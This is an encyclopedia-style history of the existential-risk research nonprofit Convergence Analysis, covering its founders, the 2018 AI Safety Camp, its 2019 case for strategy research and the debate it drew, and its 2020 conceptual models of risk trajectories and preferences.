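# The early history of Convergence Analysis: Justin Shovelain, David Kristoffersson and existential-risk strategy research

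## The founders and the start of the group, to 2018

Convergence Analysis, called Convergence for short in its early years, is a small research nonprofit. Justin Shovelain and David Kristoffersson founded it to study how best to reduce existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's long-term potential. On its profile on the donation site Every.org, the group describes its core activity as basic research on the theory behind reducing such risks. It calls this "strategy research", meaning high-level research on how to reach a high-level goal. In 2024 the group relaunched as an institute for research on AI scenarios and AI governance.

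The start of Convergence Analysis is hard to date because its founders, Justin Shovelain and David Kristoffersson, worked together before they had a registered organisation. When it announced its 2024 relaunch, Convergence Analysis described the early group as a research collaboration between the two men from 2017 to 2021. Cause IQ, a directory of US nonprofits that draws on their tax filings, gives 2018 as the year of formation.

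### Existential risk and the communities around it

An existential risk is the risk of a disaster from which humanity could never recover. Extinction is the clearest example, but a permanent collapse of civilisation or a permanent worldwide dictatorship would also count. A war that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild would not.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was writing about existential risks by 2001. According to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a book chapter about him, he warned then that nanotechnology and machine intelligence could one day keep humanity from a "transhuman" future, in which technology takes people beyond their present biological limits. The philosopher Toby Ord has a broader and shorter definition of an existential risk, as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Michael Aird, a researcher at Convergence, later suggested writing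 "the vast majority of" that potential, in case readers thought Ord meant only total destruction. Kristoffersson replied that Ord's version worked well and that the four extra words were generally not worth adding.

That exchange took place on the EA Forum, the main online meeting place of effective altruism (EA). Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and then do it. Some are longtermists, who give great weight to people who may live in the far future. Existential risk is an obvious priority for them because a single catastrophe could cut off that whole future. EA Global is the movement's conference series.

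The rationalist community overlaps with effective altruism but grew up around a different site, LessWrong. Cato Unbound's contributor biography *Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes LessWrong as a community that seeks to develop "the art of human rationality" using mathematical models and brain science. Yudkowsky, a leading member, also researched the risks of advanced AI, which have been central to the site ever since. Convergence later published on both LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum.

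### Who worked on strategy before 2017

Formal work on the dangers of advanced AI began in the 2000s, according to the scholarly history *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. Yudkowsky's employer, a Californian nonprofit called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), did some of this early work. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

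In the summer of 2009, fifteen LessWrong users moved into a big house in Santa Clara, with SIAI's backing, to learn and work on projects that might reduce existential risk. That December, SIAI invited visiting fellows to join on a rolling basis. It offered room and board, and airfare for those who needed it, but no other stipend. Fellows could work on decision theory, improve the LessWrong wiki, or write academic papers on questions such as how fast AI might take off and how the economics of AI software engineering would work. SIAI urged people to apply even if they feared they weren't good enough.

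Some papers from this period were already about strategy. One member of the 2009 summer group recalled working on papers with Carl Shulman, whose "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions" came out that July. (An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems.) In 2010 Shulman also wrote "Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity" with Anders Sandberg, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's research centre, which had been in Oxford since 2005.

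By 2017 AI safety was attracting substantial funding. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI that year, and the Long-Term Future Fund opened as a new source of grants. That autumn Sandberg led a two-month guest researcher programme on existential risk in Gothenburg. A journal's *Guest editorial* about the programme acknowledged that the study of existential risk was still not an established discipline.

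In 2017 Carrick Flynn, who handled recruitment at FHI and managed its AI strategy programme, argued that AI strategy research was being held back because its big questions were too tangled and poorly defined for most researchers to make progress on them. By AI strategy he meant the study of how humanity can best get through the transition to a world with advanced AI, including the politics, economics and ethics. The questions included whether one actor or several would control advanced AI, what drives an arms race over it and what would slow one down, and how open research should be. Somebody had to break these questions into clearer parts before specialists could work on them, a task Flynn called "disentanglement research". He named Bostrom as someone who excelled at it, and admitted that he had tried it himself and failed. As far as Flynn could tell, the only good sign that a person could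 do it was that they had done it before.

Until these questions were answered, Flynn did not know whether to recommend tighter or looser intellectual property law for machine learning, or whether a country should have a national AI laboratory. He argued against guessing because new laws are hard to reverse and arms races are easier to start than to stop. There were also too few institutions that could take people on, and FHI alone had four operations jobs to fill. He therefore advised most interested readers to build their skills and careers until the direction became clearer. He advised anyone who might have a talent for disentanglement to pick a difficult question, try to make progress on it independently, and send in the result.

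Flynn later marked the piece as no longer endorsed, so it is best read as one well-placed insider's view of the field in 2017. Shovelain and Kristoffersson, working on existential-risk strategy outside the established institutes, would have fitted the gap he described, but it is not known whether either had read the piece.

### The two founders

Shovelain writes in his LessWrong profile that "over the last sixteen years" he has worked with MIRI, EA Global, the venture capital firm Founders Fund and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. He describes the work as a mix of EA strategy, fundraising, networking, teaching, cognitive enhancement and AI safety research. He has a master's degree in computer science and bachelor's degrees in computer science, mathematics and physics.

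The newest post on that profile dates from May 2025. Sixteen years earlier is about 2009, the year of the Santa Clara summer, though Shovelain would have started somewhat earlier if he wrote the line before 2025. By his own count, then, he had about eight years in the field by 2017. He gives no dates or job titles for the individual organisations, so his role at the Singularity Institute is unclear, including whether he was a visiting fellow.

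Kristoffersson came from the software industry and has said he could always go back to it. The date of his move to AI safety is unknown, but he was active in the field by the end of 2017, when he joined the organisers of a research camp. He became Convergence's chief executive.

Kristoffersson's later comments on the EA Forum give some idea of why strategy appealed to him. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had estimated a chance of around 90% that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe, even without further work by longtermists. Kristoffersson replied that the other 10% sounded like "a problem of catastrophic proportions". He took it to imply that existential risk needed far more resources, though perhaps with more of the extra effort going to strategy than to technical AI safety. Shah answered that he was making a narrower point, that longtermists were overestimating the size of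 the risk, and Kristoffersson thanked him for the clarification.

### The first AI Safety Camp

The earliest dated event known to have included both founders is the first AI Safety Camp, a research retreat in Las Palmas, Gran Canaria, from 12 to 22 April 2018. Kristoffersson mentioned, while crediting Shovelain with an idea, that they had both been on the camp's strategy team.

Kristoffersson had also helped to set up the camp. According to a June 2018 report by Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, Linsefors went to EA Global London in November 2017 to look for people to do AI safety research with. After the conference, she and Ellen started a Facebook group for people who might be interested. Kristoffersson soon found the group, joined the first organisers' call and became the team's "international connector". The organisers were volunteers in different countries who did most of their planning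 over video calls.

The organisers' original plan, *AI Safety Research Camp*, was to hold a small trial in Gran Canaria before a main camp that summer. The topics included strategy and policy from the start, along with machine learning, human values and agent foundations (the theory of what it is to be a rational agent). The organisers had booked a flat for twelve, but when 32 people applied, most of them strong candidates, they took over a whole hostel instead and ran the full camp about three months early. AI Safety Camp's later statistics list 20 participants in five teams and a cost of €11,572, or €579 per participant.

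The camp had no teachers and did not try to persuade anyone that AI was dangerous. Participants proposed research ideas beforehand and formed teams around the most popular ones. Each team then prepared online for about six weeks, so that nobody would have to do background reading at the camp. In Las Palmas, the teams presented their ideas on the fourth day. The fifth and sixth days included sessions to help teams that were stuck, and a day off followed. The teams presented their research on the tenth day.

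It is much less clear what the strategy team got out of this. Every team wrote a short summary of its work, but Linsefors and Ellen listed further outcomes for only three teams, and the strategy team was not one of them. One of the three, which worked on bounded rationality, had won funding from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Another had written a blog post and was contributing software to a public set of AI safety tests. The third was writing a paper, which the NeurIPS machine learning conference accepted in 2021.

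AI Safety Camp's spreadsheet of papers and posts that came out of its camps lists one later piece of Convergence's work under the 2018 camp. In *Improving the future by influencing actors' benevolence, intelligence, and power*, MichaelA (Aird's user name) and Shovelain (2020) proposed judging actions by how they change the values and capabilities of the people and institutions they affect. The spreadsheet labels it a "personal post", credits no team, and notes that about a quarter of the work took place at the camp, according to Shovelain. In the post itself, MichaelA and Shovelain acknowledge earlier work by Shovelain and a draft by Sara Haxhia, but do not mention the camp. If Shovelain's estimate is right, some of what Convergence published in 2020 goes back to April 2018.

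### Dating the start

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Shovelain and Kristoffersson begin their collaboration | Convergence Analysis, looking back in 2024 |
| Late 2017 or soon after | Kristoffersson joins the organisers of the AI Safety Camp | Ellen and Linsefors, June 2018 |
| April 2018 | Both founders serve on the camp's strategy team | Kristoffersson, in a later comment |
| 2018 | The nonprofit comes into being | Cause IQ, from tax data |
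| By 2019 | The group refers to "the founding" of Convergence | Its 2019 article on strategy research |

The documents support 2017 for the start of the collaboration and 2018 for the nonprofit. These dates are compatible, since people often work together before they register an organisation. The evidence for 2018 is firmer because it comes from official filings. The evidence for 2017 is the group's own recollection seven years later. The camp organisers' report from the time places only Kristoffersson in the field that early and does not mention Convergence. Still, the founders were in a good position to remember, and a difference of one year would have gained them little. The phrase "the founding" in the 2019 article could refer to either event.

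The group may have started in 2015 or 2016, but this is unconfirmed. Shovelain says he was already working with organisations in the field by then, and he may well have been thinking about strategy, but that is not evidence of a joint project with Kristoffersson.

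## The 2019 argument for strategy research

In 2019, Siebe Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson posted *A case for strategy research* on LessWrong and the EA Forum. *A case for strategy research* argued that people trying to reduce existential risk should give strategy research a higher priority than other kinds of research, because nobody yet knew which actions would help. The three wrote that the article explained part of their motivation for founding Convergence. Rozendal, a temporary research assistant, wrote the text, Shovelain supplied many of the ideas, and Kristoffersson did much of the editing.

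### From values to action

Rozendal and his co-authors sorted research into three levels by how directly it guides action. Values research, which is roughly ethics, is about what we should care about, and it leads to a high-level goal. Someone who cares about the far future might aim to minimise existential risk, while someone who cares about animals alive today might aim to reduce the suffering of farm animals.

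The article defines strategy research as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal", with the goal itself taken as given. This research should produce a plan made up of smaller goals. Tactics research then works out how to carry out a particular part of the plan. Implementation comes last and can mean changing the minds of important people or training more researchers.

The article follows one example through all the levels. A group that values the long-term future adopts the goal of minimising existential risk. Its strategy researchers compare the risks and how soon each might arrive, and decide that the plan should include reducing competition over human-level AI. Its tactics researchers ask how to build trust and cooperation between the US and Chinese governments on AI development. The questions become narrower at each level, so the answers are easier to act on but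 useful to fewer people. Their value also depends on the answers at the levels above. If competition over AI turned out to matter little, even an excellent answer about the US and China would do little to reduce existential risk.

Rozendal and colleagues called the three levels a "spine" and added two kinds of research to support it. Informing research finds out what the world is like. Improvement research makes other research better, for instance by borrowing a useful model from economics or computer science. They gave the example of someone who hears about a better method of writing genes. That person needs a strategy to work out which risks the method affects and how to respond.

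The boundaries between these categories are blurred. A study of national AI policy could inform a strategy and also answer a tactical question. Rozendal and his co-authors preferred a broad definition, under which informing and improvement research also count as strategy research if they serve a strategy. A later Convergence post kept this definition and divided strategy research into four components.

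Effective altruists already had several names for this kind of work. FHI used "macrostrategy" for the search for crucial considerations, which are ideas or facts that would radically change the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal, such as faster economic growth. "AI strategy" meant strategy research on existential risk from AI. In Convergence's terms, the charity evaluator GiveWell did strategy when it chose its priority programmes, and either tactics or research that informed tactics when it evaluated individual charities.

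Others later used the same terms, sometimes slightly differently. Clarke's *The longtermist AI governance landscape* (2022) described strategy research as identifying good high-level goals for AI governance, and tactics research as finding plans to achieve them. In Convergence's version, strategy research also produces the plan.

### Why strategy should come first

Rozendal and his co-authors argued that strategy research is most useful to a community that knows roughly what it wants, is unlikely to change its mind, and does not yet know how to achieve it. They thought the existential-risk community was in this position.

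The goal may have been less settled than Rozendal and his co-authors assumed. Bostrom had proposed a rule of thumb, "Maxipok", that people acting for the impartial good should maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against the rule, claiming that many other ways of improving the long-term future rival existential risk reduction in expected value. If that is right, some of the extra effort should have gone into values research. Rozendal and his co-authors mentioned a rival goal in a footnote but didn't pursue it.

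Their argument begins with strategic uncertainty, which means not knowing which actions towards an agreed goal help, do nothing or do harm. To show how uncertain the field was, they listed what people would know if they had a clear strategy:

- who the relevant actors are
- what actions are available
- how the future might develop from those actions
- which sequences of actions make good plans
- how to rank the plans
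- that they have not missed anything important

They judged that the field had only a basic understanding of each. They had no measurements to support this, but they could point to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Flynn's 2017 article. Two later works on AI governance, *Components of strategic clarity* and *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, also describe a field that still lacks strategic clarity, so this part of the argument has held up well.

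Rozendal and his co-authors next argued that uncertainty leaves valuable information to find. The community had already changed its priorities after realising that AI and synthetic biology might be existential risks, and they thought more such discoveries were possible. They also listed open questions whose answers would change what people should work on: how the total risk is divided among its possible causes, when AI capabilities might take off, and how likely civilisation is to recover from a collapse.

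The article offers little evidence that researchers can answer important strategic questions with a reasonable amount of resources. Rozendal and his co-authors said they believed that some attempts at strategy research could succeed, but that it was hard to predict which ones.

They then argued that acting without a strategy can do lasting harm. If campaigners approach the wrong policymakers, or approach the right ones badly, governments might take existential risk less seriously than if nobody had spoken to them. Without strategy research, people still follow a strategy of sorts, but an unexamined one, such as trying to persuade influential people of anything that seems important.

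The article says strategy research seems safer because its advice is general and far from implementation, which leaves more time to catch mistakes. This is plausible, but a mistake in a strategy can also mislead everyone who plans or acts on it. The article calls for more research on whether strategy research is less harmful.

### The S-curve model

Rozendal and his co-authors were asking where the next researcher or grant would do the most good, not arguing that a field must finish its strategy before anyone starts on tactics. They proposed that the total value of research at each level follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

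Two problems hold strategy research back in the early phase. First, people who are unsure of their values may waste time on strategic questions that turn out not to matter to them, which more work on values can solve. Second, the strategic questions themselves are vague and tangled, and clarifying them takes the slow "disentanglement" that Flynn had asked for rather than more work on ethics.

Progress speeds up in the middle phase, when researchers know which questions matter and each good answer suggests several new ones. By the late phase, researchers have either solved the big questions or found them intractable. The remaining questions are conceptually hard, depend on information that nobody has yet, or belong to a lower level. By then tactics research has got through its own slow start, and additional effort is more useful there.

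The following numbers are invented to show how the switch happens. Suppose that settling all the strategic questions in a field would be worth 100 points, and that ten researcher-years of tactics research would be worth 20 points if the strategy were completely clear. If the strategy were less clear, the tactics research would be worth proportionally less, because some of it would go into the wrong problems.

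| Researcher-years already spent on strategy | Strategic questions settled | Value of 10 more years of strategy | Value of 10 years of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 5% | 20 | 1 |
| 20 | 25% | 40 | 5 |
| 30 | 65% | 25 | 13 |
| 40 | 90% | 10 | 18 |

In the example, strategy research is the better investment for the first 40 years. After that, tactics research is better, even though a tenth of the strategic questions are still open. The example leaves out the S-curve that tactics research would also have. Progress in strategy is slow at both ends of the table, so a field producing few insights might be just starting or nearly finished.

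Rozendal and his co-authors summarised the model in the rule "do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information". In 2019 they thought that level was strategy. They still wanted some people to work on the other levels. Moral philosophers are already specialised and might as well continue, and later discoveries could raise new questions about values. A little tactics research can also produce advice that suits many different strategies, or clear up a strategic question.

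They used the model to answer the common criticism that effective altruists spend too much time thinking and too little acting. They replied that the community was moving at about the right speed and would act more as it learned more. This answer is good only if the research is reducing the uncertainty. Otherwise, a community could use this answer to put off action indefinitely.

### When strategy research is the wrong choice

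The article acknowledges that its argument weakens in several situations, one of which is that there may not be enough time. Strategy research takes years to produce benefits, so the sooner someone expects human-level AI, the more reason they have to act on their best current guess. Rozendal and his co-authors were very unsure when it would arrive and reluctant to assume it would be soon. They worried that hasty moves, such as raising the alarm without nuance, would do harm later. They also thought many promising strategies needed a medium or long time to work, and were worth pursuing even after allowing for the chance that time would run out.

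Another possibility is that good strategic advice already exists but too few people are willing or able to act on it. In that case the money would be better spent on lobbying, or on helping people with good judgement gain influence. Some decisions also can't wait. If a government is about to adopt a premature AI policy that would be hard to reverse, it may be worth stepping in to limit the damage, even though everyone would have been better off waiting.

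Strategy research can also do harm. The article's main concern is information hazards, which are risks of harm from finding or spreading true information. For instance, a study of which failures would do the most damage to a power grid would be useful to both the grid's engineers and an attacker. Researchers who map existential risks may discover new ways to cause a catastrophe, and publishing them could inspire somebody malicious or careless. Plans can be hazardous too, because people with conflicting goals can obstruct a plan they know about. Rozendal and his co-authors generally advised against publicly identifying such conflicts unless the other side definitely knew about them already.

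They still encouraged researchers to publish their strategic ideas, including rough ones, if there was no information hazard. One commenter on LessWrong disagreed, arguing that good public work on strategy would run into information hazards and bad work would create confusion, so the expected value was probably negative. Another participant named two counterexamples. One was *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler's account of advanced AI as a collection of services. The other was FHI's paper on the "unilateralist's curse", the problem that when several people can each take an action alone, the most optimistic of them may go ahead even if it is harmful. The first commenter answered that a private research process can have good public results, and doubted that public discussion had led to Drexler's work. That distinction is fair, but it supports being careful with drafts and discussions,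 and still leaves plenty of room to publish finished work.

The article mentions two less dramatic harms. Poor research can confuse the people it is supposed to guide, and it makes good research harder to find. Strategists who exaggerate the uncertainty may also hold back careful people while reckless ones go ahead. Rozendal and his co-authors thought it very likely that a number of projects would waste money and talent. They also thought it would be hard to tell which ones, because it is difficult to trace consequences back to a particular piece of research.

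Even so, they urged donors to fund new strategy organisations and to accept that many projects would fail. Convergence was itself a new strategy organisation and stood to benefit from this advice. A footnote in the article quotes different advice for researchers from Allan Dafoe, who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI. He thought people were too uncertain about the core problems to search for the most important one, and suggested getting a feel for the research landscape instead.

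### Max's objection

The most detailed criticism came from a commenter called Max in the EA Forum discussion of the article. He was very probably Max Daniel, a member of the first cohort of FHI's Research Scholars Programme. In *What are novel major insights from longtermist macrostrategy or global priorities research*, Daniel (2020) raised the same doubt and drew a similar contrast between research and business executives' insights.

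Max welcomed the attempt to define terms and agreed that the field faced substantial strategic uncertainty, but he doubted that more strategy research would reduce it much. FHI and others had already put considerable resources into such work, and if more of it were very valuable, he would have expected to be able to name more useful results from the previous five years. He gave one good example, the finding that existential risks from human activity are much greater than natural ones. But he thought most of the remaining questions were either intractable or required close knowledge of a particular organisation or context. He was pessimistic about outside researchers "sitting at their desks" and asking in the abstract how to divide resources among existential risks. He expected that reducing strategic uncertainty would look more like executives debating their company's strategy than like Newton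 working out his theory of mechanics.

Max wanted more of what he called "easy wins". His examples included better data on AI research, interviews with US officials about how they understood AI, and a readable summary of theories about why the Industrial Revolution happened when and where it did. He thought he could list 10 to 100 such projects that he would pay for. All of them are informing research. Under Convergence's broad definition they would count as strategy research if they served a strategy, so the disagreement was partly about terminology.

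Kristoffersson accepted some of the criticism, agreeing that the spine left out much of the back-and-forth between levels and that strategy research was not useful without any tactics or data behind it. He thought a fairly small amount of both would be enough, and that "we're currently just scratching the surface". He also pointed out that the idea of existential risk reduction had itself come from something he would call research. Max had asked for examples of good strategy research and for Convergence's own plans, and Kristoffersson said he was considering writing up some concrete projects and a research agenda. Aird later wrote a list of questions for Convergence that he described as "a kind of research agenda".

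In the discussion under Rozendal and colleagues' article, Rozendal replied that the question Max thought unsuitable for outsiders at their desks was almost exactly the one Rozendal would work on next, in a summer internship at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Rozendal conceded that the article had been wrong to warn against "interacting" with the world under uncertainty, since interviewing officials or working in government is fairly safe and the danger lies in trying to change things. As for the executives, Rozendal replied that the best company strategies draw on a great deal of research by employees and consultants. Companies can also see from their profits whether a strategy is working, which people trying to prevent a catastrophe cannot. The lack of such feedback is a reason to think harder about strategy, but it also makes bad strategy research harder to detect.

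Max then narrowed the disagreement to crucial considerations. He suspected that many remained undiscovered, but thought that few were left that this type of research could reliably find. He told Kristoffersson that good strategy research from Convergence over the next few years would show that his own view was mistaken. Kristoffersson hoped to show this "sooner rather than later", but added that foundational research might need time.

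Kristoffersson put strategy research near the start of the S-curve, and Max put it near the end. A shortage of results in the first years would be consistent with both views. They also never agreed on what would count as valuable, or on a date for judging it. The field as a whole is even harder to judge because much strategy work is private, as *A summary of current work in AI governance* points out.

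The discussion Daniel started in August 2020 is the nearest thing to an early test. He asked for insights since 2015 that were new and as important as, for example, the idea that AI could matter as much as the Industrial Revolution. In November he concluded that there probably weren't any. Tobias Baumann agreed but thought the field had still made significant progress through smaller insights and by refining and spreading older ideas. Stefan Schubert suggested that the early research was so good that it quickly found most of the major insights. Daniel said his standard might be unreasonably high, but he still thought slow progress should lower people's estimate of the value of such research.

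Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy disagreed for a practical reason. Recent analysis of when advanced AI might arrive and how fast it might take off had not settled anything, she said, but it helped her decide where the foundation's money should go. She thought the world should ideally invest much more in such work. The main obstacle was that nobody had broken it into manageable problems, so it was hard to bring in many new people quickly. That obstacle supports Convergence's case for disentanglement, and Cotra's use of the analysis shows that research can be valuable without producing a new crucial consideration.

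A later essay, *Are longtermist ideas getting harder to find*, returned to Max's question. Its author read at least part of every essay in a large academic collection on longtermism and found surprisingly few ideas that were both new and likely to change what anyone should do. The author considered this weak evidence, since such books are probably meant mainly to build academic credibility. The essay recommends giving researchers narrower questions that are already known to matter, while still funding some open-ended work in case another crucial consideration turns up.

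## The research published from 2020 to 2022

In 2020 Convergence began to publish the kind of strategy research it had argued for. Max had said that good research of this kind would prove him wrong. The group mostly produced concepts and models, posted them on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and asked readers for criticism. It used very little data, and its numbers and diagrams were illustrative. Three of the four main pieces came out between 28 January and 6 February 2020. Shovelain supplied the core ideas for at least two of those three, which Aird and Kristoffersson wrote up.

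### Four components of strategy research

In *Four components of strategy research* (2020), MichaelA, Shovelain and colleagues divided the work into mapping the space, constructing strategies, modelling causality and prioritising between strategies. They expected researchers to go through these roughly in order, with some jumping back and forth.

For example, a group that wants to reduce the risk of a catastrophic pandemic maps the space by listing what people already do about the problem and what has worked on similar ones. The list might include funding PhDs in biosecurity, recruiting senior researchers, and introducing experts to policymakers. The group then looks for hybrids of these options, exaggerated versions of them, and completely different options. It also has to map the consequences, including bad ones. Overly dramatic outreach, for instance, could make policymakers less likely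 to listen next time.

Next, the group combines the options into strategies. MichaelA and colleagues advised against assessing each option by itself, because options can help or hinder each other and their order matters. One strategy might be to recruit senior researchers first, then train the PhD students under their supervision, and approach policymakers last. A quicker strategy would be to approach policymakers immediately.

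The group models causality by working out what each strategy would lead to, partly from what similar strategies have done in the past. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the slow strategy has a 40% chance of producing a policy worth 100 points. The quick one has a 60% chance of producing the same policy, but also a 20% chance of alienating policymakers, which would lose 150 points. The group then prioritises the slow strategy, because its expected value is 40 points and the quick one's is 30. If the group had left the risk of alienating policymakers out of its causal model, it would have valued the quick strategy at 60 points and ranked it first.

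The first commenter on the EA Forum found all this fairly intuitive and asked, "What is the novelty here?" Aird replied that good models often seem intuitive because they put into words what people already half know. For example, it seems obvious that people buy more of something when it is cheaper, but economists who stated this explicitly could then find things that were not obvious. He conceded that a model may add nothing if people already recognise all of its parts clearly. This is a fair defence of such models in general, but the post contains no example of somebody using this one to choose a better strategy, and the model has no known use outside Convergence.

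Another commenter, EdoArad, expected modelling causality to be the hard part and asked whether Convergence had worked on it. Aird suspected the same, but thought mapping was harder than it looked, because people who have mapped part of a space easily assume they have mapped most of it. He thought some of effective altruism's biggest successes came from noticing consequences that most people had ignored, such as famine after a nuclear war. He believed Convergence would soon release tools for modelling causality.

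### The state-space model

A week after the post on the four components, Kristoffersson and Shovelain (2020), in *State Space of X-Risk Trajectories*, proposed a way to graph humanity's situation. Their example assumes that humanity may develop either "friendly" AI, which helps to make the future permanently safe, or "unfriendly" AI, which causes an existential catastrophe. Each point on the graph is a possible state of the world, with the distance to unfriendly AI on the horizontal axis and the distance to friendly AI on the vertical axis. When either distance reaches zero, the world has reached that outcome and stays there.

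A trajectory is the path the world takes from point to point. Its direction shows how far the world moves towards one outcome for each step towards the other. The world's speed along it depends mainly on how fast technology develops. Neither axis shows time, so the same path could take 5 years or 50, and the world might advance suddenly whenever somebody has an important insight.

Suppose the world is 100 units from friendly AI and 10 units from unfriendly AI. Each year it moves 5 units towards friendly AI and 1 unit towards unfriendly AI. Unfriendly AI arrives after ten years, with friendly AI still 50 units away. If general technological progress doubles the speed, the same catastrophe happens after five years. But if safety research changes the direction, so that the world moves only 0.4 units a year towards unfriendly AI, friendly AI arrives after 20 years, with unfriendly AI still 2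 units away.

A commenter, adamShimi, who was thinking of moving from distributed computing to AI safety, used the model to explain that distributed computing research would speed the world along its current path, while AI safety research could change the path. Kristoffersson said this was exactly the kind of intuition the model was meant to convey. In practice, speed and direction are harder to separate, because a world that moves faster has less time to change course.

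Rozendal drew a more surprising conclusion. It seems like common sense that research is good if it brings a good outcome closer by more than it brings a bad one closer. Rozendal pointed out that this is wrong when the bad outcome is nearer to begin with. To help, a project has to move the world towards the two outcomes in at least the same ratio as the remaining distances, which in his example were 100 and 10. The projects in this table are invented:

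| Project | Distance left to friendly AI | Distance left to unfriendly AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 units towards friendly AI, 2 towards unfriendly | 90 | 8 | 11.3 |
| 10 units towards friendly AI, 1 towards unfriendly | 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 10 units towards friendly AI, 0.5 towards unfriendly | 90 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The project in the second row advances friendly AI five times as much as unfriendly AI, but still leaves the world in a worse position because it covers a tenth of the distance to safety and a fifth of the distance to catastrophe. Rozendal suggested that a government could refuse to fund projects with a ratio below 10, though he doubted whether it could enforce this while countries were competing. Researchers could also use the rule to assess their own projects, if they allowed for their bias in favour of their own work.

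All of this depends on knowing the distances, which nobody does. Kristoffersson and Shovelain did not settle what distance meant, but suggested working hours, bits of information, computing time, calendar time or probability. They also suggested a more modest use for the graph, which was helping researchers find out where they disagree. Two researchers might agree on how much a safety programme would bend the trajectory but disagree on whether that would be enough, because one thinks unfriendly AI is much closer.

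They also left uncertainty for later. In principle, a probability distribution over positions would replace the single point and shift at each step like a random walk that drifts in one direction. When adamShimi asked whether they planned to represent uncertainty and speed on the graph, Kristoffersson replied that these would "definitely be part of further work on the trajectories model". They also planned separate versions for biological and nuclear risks and a software simulator. It is not known whether the group completed any of this or whether anyone else built on the model. Kristoffersson and Shovelain acknowledged that the model wouldn't do much good unless somebody calibrated it or combined it with more applied work.

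The strongest criticism came in 2023 from a commenter called nathanhb, who pictured the way to safe AI as a narrow ridge with deadly drops on both sides. On this view, every route to safety passes close to disaster for a long time, and carefully selecting research that helps safety more than danger is a distraction from putting safety first throughout the dangerous stretch, using both safety research and governance. Nobody replied to the comment. The graph could show such a ridge as a long path close to the unfriendly axis, so the criticism is a bigger problem for the advice Rozendal drew from the model than for the model itself.

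### Preferences as a field of arrows

The earliest of the three winter pieces, *Using vector fields to visualise preferences and make them consistent* (MichaelA and Shovelain, 2020), represents preferences with a tool from physics. A vector field gives every point an arrow, which can show, for example, how water flows. In the paper, each point is a possible state of the world, and its arrow points in the direction someone would like to move from there. A longer arrow means a stronger preference.

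One of their graphs plots wealth on the horizontal axis and security on the vertical. The arrows all point at least slightly up and to the right, since the person always wants more of both. They are longest where security is low, and they turn towards wealth as security rises. A second set of arrows can show what would actually make the person happier, and the angle between the two sets shows where the person is mistaken.

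If the preferences are consistent, every arrow points uphill on a single landscape. The height of the landscape at each point is the person's utility, a number for how much they like that state. This fails when preferences go in a circle. In the post's example, Alice prefers car A to car B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. She could keep trading for a car she likes better and end up with the one she started with, but no landscape lets someone go uphill at every step and return to where they began. A dealer who charged her for each trade could take her money indefinitely, a trick known as a money pump.

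The curl of a vector field is the amount it swirls at each point. MichaelA and Shovelain proposed to repair inconsistent preferences by using the Helmholtz theorem to remove the curl. Under the theorem, a sufficiently smooth field that fades away at a distance is the sum of a part with no curl and a part that only circulates. They would keep the part with no curl and derive a utility function from it.

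The same idea works on a short list of options. Suppose there are only three cars, and Alice would pay £500 to swap B for A, £200 to swap C for B, and £200 to swap A for C. A dealer could collect £900 each time she went round. That is £300 per swap, so the repair subtracts £300 from each preference:

| Alice's preference | Original strength | Circular part | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | £500 | £300 | £200 |
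| B over C | £200 | £300 | −£100 |
| C over A | £200 | £300 | −£100 |

The last column adds up to zero, so the money pump no longer works. A negative number means the preference has changed direction. Alice now values A £100 more than C, and C £100 more than B. The repair has made her consistent by reversing two of her three preferences, which may not be what she would have chosen.

Aird and Shovelain had not yet carried out the repair. They believed that it should work in up to three dimensions and that a version for more dimensions probably existed. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy later described one in the comments, which finds the utility function whose arrows have the smallest total squared difference from the original arrows. Under suitable conditions there is only one answer, apart from a constant that makes no difference. Getting the original arrows is harder, because in real life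 one knows at most a few of a person's preferences, and the post has no precise method for filling in the rest. Aird had drawn most of the graphs by trying equations until the shapes looked right.

Linsefors, the AI Safety Camp organiser, had independently thought of a similar model but disagreed about how to use it. She argued that if the points are states of the world, there is nothing wrong with wanting to move in a circle or a spiral. Someone who wants to travel when at home and wants to be home when travelling isn't necessarily confused. If the points are whole histories of the world, circular preferences are inconsistent, but then it is unclear what the arrows mean. This is a serious objection, because making the preferences consistent would remove a reasonable wish for variety along with any real mistakes. Aird had told another critic that he was agnostic about whether to make circular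 preferences consistent or to accept them and satisfy them as well as possible.

This post has the clearest record of later attention. niplav (2022), a pseudonymous writer, started a set of notes on making inconsistent preferences consistent with as few changes as possible. niplav described the work as closely related to Aird and Shovelain's and believed it was an independent reinvention, but could not rule out having read their post and forgotten it. A longer article, *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, summarises their post and notes that it strongly resembles Hodge decomposition, the method in the table above. The article also covers a method that changes as few rankings as possible. With Alice's three cars, this method would reverse only one preference, but because it ignores the prices, it does not determine which one.

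### Benevolence, intelligence and power

By July 2020 the group had turned to practical advice. That month MichaelA and Shovelain published a framework, part of which may go back to the 2018 camp, for people considering a major action, such as founding an organisation or running a workshop for AI researchers. Users of the framework consider how the action would change the benevolence, intelligence and power of the people and institutions it affects. Benevolence is how well their values fit the goal of improving the long-term future. Intelligence is the knowledge and mental abilities that help them make and carry out plans. Power is everything else that helps them carry out plans, such as money, political office or physical force.

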